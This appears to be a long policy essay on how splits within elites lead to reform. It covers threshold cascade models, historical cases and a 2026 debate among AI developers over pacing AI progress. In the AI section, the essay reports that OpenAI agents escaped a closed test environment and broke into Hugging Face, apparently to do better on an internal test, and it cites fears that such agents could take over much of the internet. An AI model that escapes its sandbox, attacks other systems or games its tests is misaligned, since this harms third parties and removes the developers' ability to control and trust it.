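The comparison group would also be hard to define. A ruling party is supposed to act together, so a public quarrel among its leaders is notable. Companies in the same industry already compete, and may disagree about a proposed rule because it would affect their costs differently. A researcher would have to decide which disagreements amounted to a split before knowing which ones led to regulation.

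Political splits also lead to reform more directly, because members of a divided government can change the law themselves or let an election go ahead. A company that wants stricter rules for its industry still has to persuade a legislature, regulator or court, so a study of industries would need to measure how ready the government was to act as well as how divided the companies were.

The findings about repression are the least likely to carry over. Del Río and Higashijima's explanation depends on soldiers who will fire on a crowd and on rulers who can ban opposition parties. Companies, including AI developers, can sue a defecting company, shut it out of their trade association or dismiss an employee who refuses to work, but they usually can't stop that company or employee from talking to the government. They can also take over the defecting company's customers, which a dictator's loyal ministers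 have no need to do.

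## What makes a split useful to reformers, and what makes it fail?

Liberalisation has followed fewer than half of the recorded splits in authoritarian ruling parties. A split can fail because the first person to defect usually needs others to follow, and whether they do may depend on one colleague's mood or prospects.

### Ten ministers who watch one another

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions such as joining a strike or a riot, which become safer as more people make them. He defined a person's threshold as the number of others they must see act before they act themselves. Someone may have a low threshold because they feel strongly or because they have little to lose, so two people with the same threshold may have different politics.

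Imagine a government of ten ministers. One would resign even if nobody else did, so her threshold is 0. Two others would each resign once two colleagues had. The remaining seven have thresholds of 3, 4, 5 and so on, up to 9. The first minister resigns, but everyone else is waiting for at least two resignations, so nobody follows her.

Now suppose one of the ministers with a threshold of 2 quarrels with the president, and his threshold falls to 1. He resigns after the first minister. Two resignations are enough for the next minister to leave, which makes three, and so on until all ten have gone.

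| Cabinet | Thresholds | Average | Ministers who defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quarrel | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| After the quarrel | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Nobody will go first | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule that a cascade reaches everyone only if, at every stage, more people are willing to act than have already acted. Before the quarrel, one minister has left and only one has a threshold of 1 or less, so the cascade stops. The third cabinet is much more eager for change than the other two, but its cascade never starts.

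Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. Reporters would probably describe the first cabinet as loyal apart from one dissenter and the second as full of dissent, even though the two differ only by one step in one person's threshold.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes moved a little before their threshold or failed to move after it, and found that these small deviations often let a cascade continue past a missing threshold. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so it would help ten ministers less than a crowd. Insiders also differ in power. In the model of collapsing states in *Apparent strength conceals instability* (2013), most of a ruling coalition's factions can leave in a single cascade while a few of the strongest remain. For example, nine civilian ministers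 might resign while a general whose troops still obey him stays in place.

### Why almost nobody sees it coming

Before anyone defects, a president can't tell which ministers would follow a single colleague and which would leave only after nine others had, because they all applaud his speeches. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) distinguishes what people privately want from what they say in public. In his model, people weigh the rewards of supporting a side against the discomfort of pretending. The rewards grow with the number of people already on that side, so as an opposition grows, people who had kept quiet find it easier to join.

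Governments and their enemies can therefore both be badly wrong about how secure a government is. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Early in 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where communist governments had looked invincible because people hid their dislike of them.

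Some evidence for cascades comes from East Germany. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), the economist Susanne Lohmann studied five cycles of protest in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and argued that people learned from the size of earlier demonstrations how many others were discontented. But these protesters were ordinary citizens. Kuran assumes that nobody outside the party leaderships can affect the outcome alone. This is reasonable for someone in a crowd but doubtful for a general or the head of a large company. A small group of powerful people, such as ten ministers, can also meet in private and agree to resign together.

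Another weakness of the model is that thresholds become visible only after people act, so a scholar can always find a set that fits what happened. In 2025 the law firm Perkins Coie refused to give in to pressure from the Trump administration, and Jenner & Block and WilmerHale then sued the administration too. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) presents this as a cascade. But nine other large firms made deals with the administration that spring, so lawyers watching their rivals could have found a precedent for either choice. Although the model explains why one defection may matter enormously, scholars can't use it to predict which one will.

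### Something the elite cannot replace

Historical cases suggest five conditions that might make a split more useful to reformers:

- the defector controls something that the rest of the elite can't replace;
- outside pressure has made the old position costly;
- a specific reform is ready;
- defectors have somewhere safe to go;
- the split lasts until somebody enforces the reform.

This list is drawn from famous cases, so it is bound to fit some of them. Nobody has tested it as a whole on a sample that includes failures.

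The best-supported condition for a useful split is that the defector controls something irreplaceable. Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* points out that a ruler's pillars of support can withhold labour, money, moral approval or obedience. But each of these comes from many people, and a ruler who loses one supplier will look for another. When General Xu Qinxian refused to march on Beijing in 1989, Deng Xiaoping had other commanders. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, it had other physicists. By contrast, only the King could create new peers in 1832, and in 1997 the big tobacco companies could not recover the secrets that Liggett had promised to the states.

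Rulers may also create this weakness by trying to protect themselves. Many dictators guard against coups by splitting their armed forces into units that watch one another. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect where rulers had used a broad set of precautions against coups. Dahl suggests that this helps explain why some regimes that look extremely stable collapse so quickly.

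Controlling something irreplaceable isn't enough by itself to force reform. South Africa could not easily replace the foreign loans it lost in 1985, but its government did without them and kept the African National Congress illegal for more than four years afterward. A government with soldiers and some savings can outlast a shortage that would bankrupt a company in months.

### Pressure, and who is paying attention

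In the threshold model, outside pressure matters because it can lower many people's thresholds at once. Birmingham's shopkeepers, for example, were losing customers, and DuPont expected strict American rules if it blocked a treaty. The pressure need not come from a crowd. Disraeli was mostly responding to the Liberals' majority in the Commons, and Taiwan's ruling party began to open up while it still expected to win elections.

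Pressure can also unite an elite. London's shopkeepers and professionals volunteered as constables against the Chartists in 1848, and news of a slave revolt helped defeat abolition in 1791. Political scientists who study business have found that the result depends partly on how many people are paying attention.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of jobs can be lost, but the rules are technical, so voters seldom follow them and politicians gain little by mastering them. Legislators tended to defer to managers' organisations, which usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes this more to expertise and lobbying than to campaign donations. Managers had much less control over executive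 pay once newspapers had made it a public scandal.

Mark Smith, in *American Business and Political Power* (2000), studied issues on which American business was united, using the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce. He found that even when united, companies often lost unless the public agreed with them. The issues that unite business, such as taxes and pollution, also attract heavy news coverage, so legislators know that voters will notice how they vote. Companies did better when they had first changed public opinion, for example by funding think tanks.

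Smith's finding counts against the view that reformers need a divided industry. If a united industry can lose whenever voters care enough, campaigners might do better to win over the public than to look for a friendly company. Culpepper's cases suggest that a defector could still help on technical questions that few voters follow. A company that breaks with its industry can give legislators a second expert opinion, and may turn a quiet dispute into news. Neither scholar set out to test this, and the direction of cause is uncertain in both books, because newspapers may pay attention to an issue only after business has begun to lose control of it.

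### Do radicals help or hurt?

Disruptive tactics can raise the pressure, but they may frighten the insiders whom moderate campaigners are trying to win over. Sociologists call the influence of radicals on the moderates in their own movement the radical flank effect. In Przeworski's game, moderates can't get a deal unless radicals keep up the strikes.

*Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), by the sociologist Herbert Haines, examines the income of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Haines found that moderate groups received much more outside money as radical ones became prominent, a good deal of it from foundations and companies. Donors seem to have preferred the moderates to the radicals. Other things also changed in those years, so the radicals may not have caused all of the increase.

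Experiments can isolate the effect better. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) asked Americans to read about invented animal rights and climate campaigns. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, because the moderates then looked more reasonable. A group with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

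A real protest was followed by a similar but small change. The climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, and Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to show larger increases. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest.

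Violence looks riskier. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared American counties that were more and less exposed to black-led protests in the 1960s. Peaceful protests, especially those that police attacked, moved white voters towards the Democrats. Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined 106 large nonviolent campaigns and found that having an armed group on the same side made no consistent difference to success, although it tended to reduce participation.

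Nonviolent disruption therefore seems more likely to help moderates than to hurt them. But these studies measured donations, opinions, votes and the success of campaigns, and none tracked whether a minister or a company director defected. An insider who must justify a deal to angry colleagues may react to a blocked motorway very differently from a survey respondent.

### A reform on the table and a way out

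A ready proposal is most useful when the opportunity may be short. James Stephen had a draft bill ready when Grenville took office in 1806, and Suárez gave Franco's parliament a text it could vote on within months. But reformers don't always need one. MPs rewrote the Second Reform Act clause by clause while they were passing it, and South Africa's negotiators had no agreed constitution when de Klerk released Mandela. A ready proposal also isn't enough on its own. The companies behind the American climate bill of 2009 had published a detailed plan months before the House voted, but the bill never became law.

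In the threshold model, protection reduces the number of people who must defect before others will join them. A minister who expects prison may wait for nine colleagues to go first, but one offered a safe job might wait for only two. Many of the Francoists who voted to abolish their own chamber could expect to keep their pensions, and some hoped for seats in the next one. Protection probably matters more for followers than for leaders. Peel split his party knowing it could end his career, and Zhao Ziyang lost his freedom, but few people are as willing to make such sacrifices for their convictions.

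Money and pardons may not be enough to change minds. Freddy Guevara, a former leader of Venezuela's opposition, recalls in The Bulwark's *Shame Won't Save Us From the Autocrats* that his movement offered officials "golden parachutes" and pardons. He now thinks it was a mistake to take so little interest in the beliefs and friendships that tied them to the government.

Protecting defectors can harm the public. A promise of amnesty may persuade a police chief to stand aside, but it also gives the next one reason to think he can get away with torture. Waging Nonviolence calls this the "persuasion-punishment tradeoff". Chile's elected governments faced it for years while General Pinochet still commanded the army. The Bulwark also cites the scholars Duncan McCargo and Rendy Wadipalapa, who warn of "toxic alliances", in which disreputable politicians join a reform movement to clean up their image.

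### When a united elite does more for reform

The sociologist Mark Mizruchi argues that reformers can suffer when an elite becomes divided. In *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013), he describes the heads of America's largest companies after the Second World War as fairly united and moderate. Many worked through the Committee for Economic Development, an executives' group founded in 1942, which accepted that government should try to keep employment high. They were moderate partly because strong unions and an active government limited what they could get, and the boards of the big banks helped unite them by bringing executives from different industries together to settle their differences.

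In the 1970s companies organised against unions and new regulation, and by the early 1980s they had mostly won. After that they needed one another less. Banks lost their central place, and about a third of the 500 largest industrial companies disappeared in the takeovers of the 1980s. Individual companies kept winning tax breaks and favours, but Mizruchi thinks they lost the ability to act on problems they shared. One was the cost of health insurance, which most large employers paid for their staff. Several business groups had shown interest in national reform, but in February 1994 the Chamber of Commerce turned against President Clinton's plan and the Business Roundtable endorsed a rival one.

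Mizruchi's argument and the case for elite splits may apply to different kinds of reform. In Birmingham no shop wanted to desegregate alone, so the protesters needed a business committee that could make a promise on behalf of all the shops. A more divided group of merchants could not have done that. But when a government can impose a rule on a whole industry, as the American states could on tobacco companies, one defector can help even if the other companies object.

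Business elites were also not fully united in the postwar decades. The National Association of Manufacturers, which was more conservative, fought much of what the Committee for Economic Development accepted. And if executives were moderate because of strong unions and an active government, the unions and government might have won many of the reforms without executives' support. Mizruchi's evidence fits the view that elites, united or not, support reform when outsiders can penalize them for refusing.

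### The split that closed in 1877

After the American Civil War, reformers in the South had the support of part of the national elite, the northern Republicans who controlled Congress and the army. Some of these Republicans believed that black men had a right to vote, and most could see that black men would vote Republican. Between 1867 and 1870 they forced the defeated southern states to let black men vote and added a ban on racial discrimination in voting to the Constitution. White terrorist groups such as the Ku Klux Klan tried to reverse this by murdering and beating voters. In 1871 Congress let President Ulysses Grant use troops against them. He suspended the right to challenge detention in nine counties of South Carolina, and hundreds of arrests broke up the Klan there.

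Northern support soon weakened. In 1872 a group called the Liberal Republicans left the party, partly over corruption and partly because they wanted to stop intervening in the South. A depression began in 1873, and the next year Democrats won the House of Representatives. In 1875 armed white men in Mississippi set out to keep Republicans from voting. The governor asked for troops, but Republicans in Ohio had warned that sending them would lose the party their own state's election, and Grant's attorney general answered that the public was "tired out" by the South's annual outbreaks. No troops came in time, and the Democrats took Mississippi.

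The presidential election of 1876 ended in a dispute over 20 electoral votes. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, needed one of them to win, and Rutherford Hayes, the Republican, needed all 20. A commission with a Republican majority of one gave them all to Hayes, and Democrats in the House threatened to delay the count past inauguration day. In late February 1877, Hayes's allies met southern Democrats in Washington and assured them that he would stop defending the last Republican governments in South Carolina and Louisiana. The delay ended, and Hayes took office in March. In April he ordered the soldiers guarding the two statehouses back to barracks, and both governments fell.

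Historians disagree about how much this bargain changed. C. Vann Woodward argued in 1951 that it was a broad deal that included aid for southern railways. Critics reply that several of its supposed terms never took effect, and that Grant was already giving up on the two governments. Democrats controlled every other southern state by then, so the bargain looks more like the end of a long retreat than its cause.

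Many black men still voted in the 1880s, despite fraud and violence. In 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but Republican senators from western silver-mining states helped Democrats shelve it so that the Senate could deal with the currency. Southern states then used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar measures to stop almost all black men from voting. The number of registered black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Effective federal protection returned only with the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

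By 1870 southern reformers had allies with an army, a specific reform and a safe base in the North, so most of the other conditions on the list were largely met. The reformers lost because their allies decided enforcement was no longer worth the effort, and because opponents of the reform controlled the local courts and police. Reform can survive the loss of its original allies if someone else is able and willing to enforce it. The Republicans nominated an opponent of the Civil Rights Act within weeks of its passage, but President Johnson's government kept enforcing it, and the new black voters of the late 1960s gave later politicians a reason to continue.

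Armies that change sides are especially unreliable allies. Katz (2026), in *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?*, reports Sean Paul Ashley's study of nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013. Where security forces had defected, coups and civil wars were more likely afterwards and the new regimes were less democratic. Egypt's army abandoned Mubarak in 2011 and overthrew his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. Katz adds that officers often defect to avoid fighting one another, not because they have come to support democracy. However, the armies that defect may be those already used to interfering in politics, in which case they might have caused trouble anyway.

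Unarmed movements often have no force of their own to fall back on. The political scientist Killian Clarke thinks this is why the old regime sometimes returns, according to Stanford FSI's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*. Even so, about two-thirds of democratic revolutions survive.

### Advice on encouraging defection

Several organisations now advise opponents of elected leaders with authoritarian aims on how to divide those leaders' supporters. *Fracturing Authoritarian Coalitions* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends contesting elections even when they are unfair, giving defectors political support, campaigning on issues such as corruption that cut across party lines, tying protests to particular policies, and backing courts and other institutions that resist. It cites technology executives in Israel who opposed a plan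 to weaken the courts, and Brazilian commanders who resigned when President Jair Bolsonaro tried to politicise the military.

These recommendations came from a one-day workshop of scholars in November 2025. They fit the threshold model, because support makes defecting easier. The examples illustrate the advice but don't test it. Perry World House notes that Bolsonaro also lacked support in Congress and faced strong courts, so it is hard to say how much difference the resignations made.

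Adam Fefer, a researcher at the Horizons Project, an American pro-democracy group, distinguishes "breaking" with an institution from "binding" within it. Just Security's *When Loyalties Shift*, which he co-wrote, gives examples of both. The investor Ron Conway broke with Salesforce's philanthropic arm by resigning from its board after the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called for troops in San Francisco. Benioff later apologised, though many employees had also criticised him. An example of binding is that members of the Ohio National Guard used encrypted chats to discuss whether they would take part in political deployments. The two can work together if insiders organise colleagues and collect information while people outside draw attention to it.

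Resigning and staying each have an obvious risk. As Waging Nonviolence points out, someone more loyal may replace a person who resigns. Someone who stays may achieve nothing and still believe they are helping, as David Barclay perhaps did during his years of discouraging Quakers from lobbying against the slave trade. Pinckney and Trilling found that refusal works better than verbal protest, which gives Fefer's advice some support. But their finding doesn't show whether it is better to stay or leave, because a person who refuses an order can do either. Private persuasion also leaves few records when it fails. Most research on why people defect concerns soldiers, who face different dangers from a bishop or a company director.

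Ami Fields-Meyer, who wrote the Bulwark article, and Julia Angwin interviewed more than 100 activists on five continents. Far more described trying to engage with people on the other side than to shame them. The article recommends aiming for small shifts, such as making a passive opponent neutral. Several of the activists quoted come from movements that lost, in Hong Kong, Venezuela and Russia. They know what they would do differently, but nobody can tell whether it would have worked.

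Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Moral Ambition, an organisation that looked into funding work of this kind, describes a review of 1,500 studies of programmes to support democracy. Most were about civic education and informing voters, and fewer than 15 percent gave any cost figures. It concluded that it is still largely unknown which tactics work best, and where.

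## Where do the leading AI developers disagree?

The AI developers split without outside encouragement. Around the end of 2020, a group of senior staff left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei led them and now runs the company. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his theory was that a company that built AI carefully and still did well would push its competitors to copy its methods. He calls this a "race to the top".

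Two more breaks came in 2023. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so he could talk about the technology's dangers without worrying about the effect on the company. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Many people suspected a dispute over safety, though in its announcement the board said only that he had not been candid with it. The board had the legal power to remove him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board could not have replaced them, and Altman was back within days.

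In March 2023, Elon Musk signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Amodei thought a pause made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares studying the dangers of AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### From a petition to a common position

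In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way to pause AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The company had been studying recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, apparently to do better on an internal test.

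On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in full in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

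They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was needed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether one would ever be needed, but thought it negligent to have no plan. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A third OpenAI employee, who signed as viemccoy, opposed stopping at all. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

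Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was much too soft. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean either the hacking incidents of that summer or the replacement of humanity. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it. Mowshowitz shares many of Soares's fears but thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it brought in more signatures.

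The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. An early count using staff numbers from LinkedIn found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI division, Google DeepMind. Many of the employees who hadn't signed may not have seen the statement yet.

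Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the statement, and their companies endorsed it, so this was not a revolt by staff against their employers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Over the next few weeks some of the leaders went further than the petition. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

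In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He worried that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, and he thought every developer should act as if the incident had been its own.

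He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do so too and that he agreed about pacing, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk also responded favourably. Less than seven weeks after the petition, the heads of three competing developers had publicly supported slower progress.

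### A speed limit or a ceiling

The developers had not agreed on how to slow down. Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every developer to accept the same one.

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published proposals that would limit different things. One of Amodei's five principles for a federal law is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop better ones. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for itself.

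If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers from using the latest one for about a sixth of the time. With a 90-day wait, they could start using each model only when its successor was ready, so they would always be working with the previous generation.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes "relative to people". They also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI in the meantime.

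A speed limit would give people longer to prepare but let AI eventually reach any level of ability, while a ceiling would let companies race until they came near it. A waiting period is also easier to define than a ceiling. An inspector would need to know when training ended and which models the researchers were using, whereas a ceiling requires an agreed way to compare an AI system's abilities with people's. A law could contain both rules, but a company that had agreed to "pacing" in September could still object to either.

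Neither company wants to stop developing AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Altman differ in emphasis on China. In September Altman called for a compact between Washington and Beijing, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he would keep American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, called the restrictions a failure.

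### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it later.

Shortly before the pacing statement, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter that presented open weights as a way to make AI safer. Its signatories appealed to the tradition of open-source software, in which programmers learn from and improve one another's work. Huang made a similar case in 2025, saying that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei believed about AI and that safe development should happen in the open.

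Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position. In it, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could overtake the United States and that people could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. But Willison records that he insisted Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

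The developers' stated positions therefore differ less than their rhetoric suggests. The disagreement could still become serious if governments began requiring approval before a model's release. A company that sells access to its model can promise to watch for misuse and switch off a dangerous feature, but one that publishes the weights can't promise either. A cautious regulator might then refuse to approve open models even if no law banned them.

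Other developers fall between Anthropic and Nvidia. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some smaller models but keep their best ones closed, and xAI has published older versions of its Grok models. OpenAI said it hoped to develop the tools for pacing with other developers and "the open-source community".

### Who should be able to stop a release

Amodei has proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. It could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also wants a body to review models before launch, according to The Next Web. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei doubts that existing institutions can move fast enough.

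Altman has called for American regulation, and in November OpenAI proposed safety standards that all developers would share. Musk backed a California safety bill in 2024 that OpenAI and Meta opposed. Mowshowitz found employees of Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns, conspicuously missing from the signatories of the pacing statement.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has been the most hostile to government control. On the day the pacing statement came out, he complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and told The New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that two months later, at a White House meeting, he said technology companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls. These were voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating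 ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Zuckerberg could accept them without giving any official the power to block a model.

Even supporters of regulation may disagree about which government should write the rules. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also wants people to be able to sue a careless developer even if it has complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would normally prefer a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits, so these positions count slightly against the suspicion that Anthropic is one of Yandle's bootleggers.

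### Disagreements inside the companies

A company's position on AI can be little more than the view of whoever runs it. Zuckerberg's chief scientist at Meta, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing statement on the same day that Zuckerberg attacked predictions of doom. So did Meta's director of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

At Anthropic, people who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. Coxon left, while Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, stayed, although he personally puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He judges the current models to be low-risk. Someone can hold both views if they expect much more capable models soon, but they then have to decide whether they are more useful inside the company or outside it.

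David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's public safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's work on the reports put him in a better position than most critics to judge the company. But people who leave an employer are more likely than those who stay to think badly of it, and a few resignations can't show how many colleagues agree.

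On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Unless many people follow his advice, the developers will probably replace those who leave, as Los Alamos replaced Joseph Rotblat, and the safety teams may be left with people who are less worried.

Amodei's own account of recruitment gives some support to Bengio's idea that employees have bargaining power. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If rivals respond to losing a few recruits, Anthropic might respond to losing a few dozen researchers. Amodei would presumably reply that they should stay, since he thinks a careful company has more influence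 when it is also a leading one.

### Conscience

The resignations are the best evidence of conscience, because the people who left gave up good jobs and gained no obvious commercial advantage. Coxon left about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, though this may have been a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, since former employees can often keep shares they have already earned.

It's harder to judge a company by the same test. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic delayed without waiting for competitors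 to do the same, which a company interested only in winning would have little reason to do.

But part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft, and those weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property. Mowshowitz also objects to the strategy behind Amodei's sacrifices. By remaining a leading developer, Anthropic encourages other companies to be more responsible but also to build superintelligence faster. Amodei admits this tension but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. Mowshowitz believes even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and if so, persuading other companies to adopt them isn't worth speeding up the race.

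In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The finding doesn't quite contradict Amodei's essays, though it looks bad beside them. He had written that progress would still seem fast under pacing, and a company with improving tools can hold back and still move faster than it did a year earlier. To judge whether Anthropic held back, outsiders would need to know how fast it could have gone.

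### Competition

Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf thinks the head of the leading company shouldn't set the pace for the others.

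Amodei presents the same fact as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's investors can therefore accept the proposal more easily, but outsiders have less reason to treat it as proof of good faith.

Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have expected the measures to cost little, or regulation to hurt competitors more than Anthropic. The price had been unstable since the shares began trading eleven days earlier, so one morning's rise is weak evidence for either explanation.

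Some critics suspect that all the large developers want rules that smaller companies couldn't afford to follow. The Next Web calls this "a charge, not a proven motive". A review before every launch would cost Google, with its large advertising income, proportionally far less than a new company. The companies that argue for openness also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains models, so a slowdown would threaten its sales, while open weights give more companies a reason to buy its products. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little if free models undercut the companies that charge for theirs. Zuckerberg and Huang may well believe what they say about openness, but it suits their businesses at least as well as pacing suits Anthropic's.

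Musk's position can also be read as self-interested. A company that is behind gains if the leading companies stop, and he started xAI within months of asking other developers to pause. But he was warning about AI long before he started the company, so rivalry can't be the only reason for his warnings.

### Self-preservation

OpenAI had the most immediate reason to fear carrying on, since its agents had attacked another company. In September, Altman said that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). This resembles Peel's argument for repealing the Corn Laws, that the people in charge should give something up so the public will let them stay in charge.

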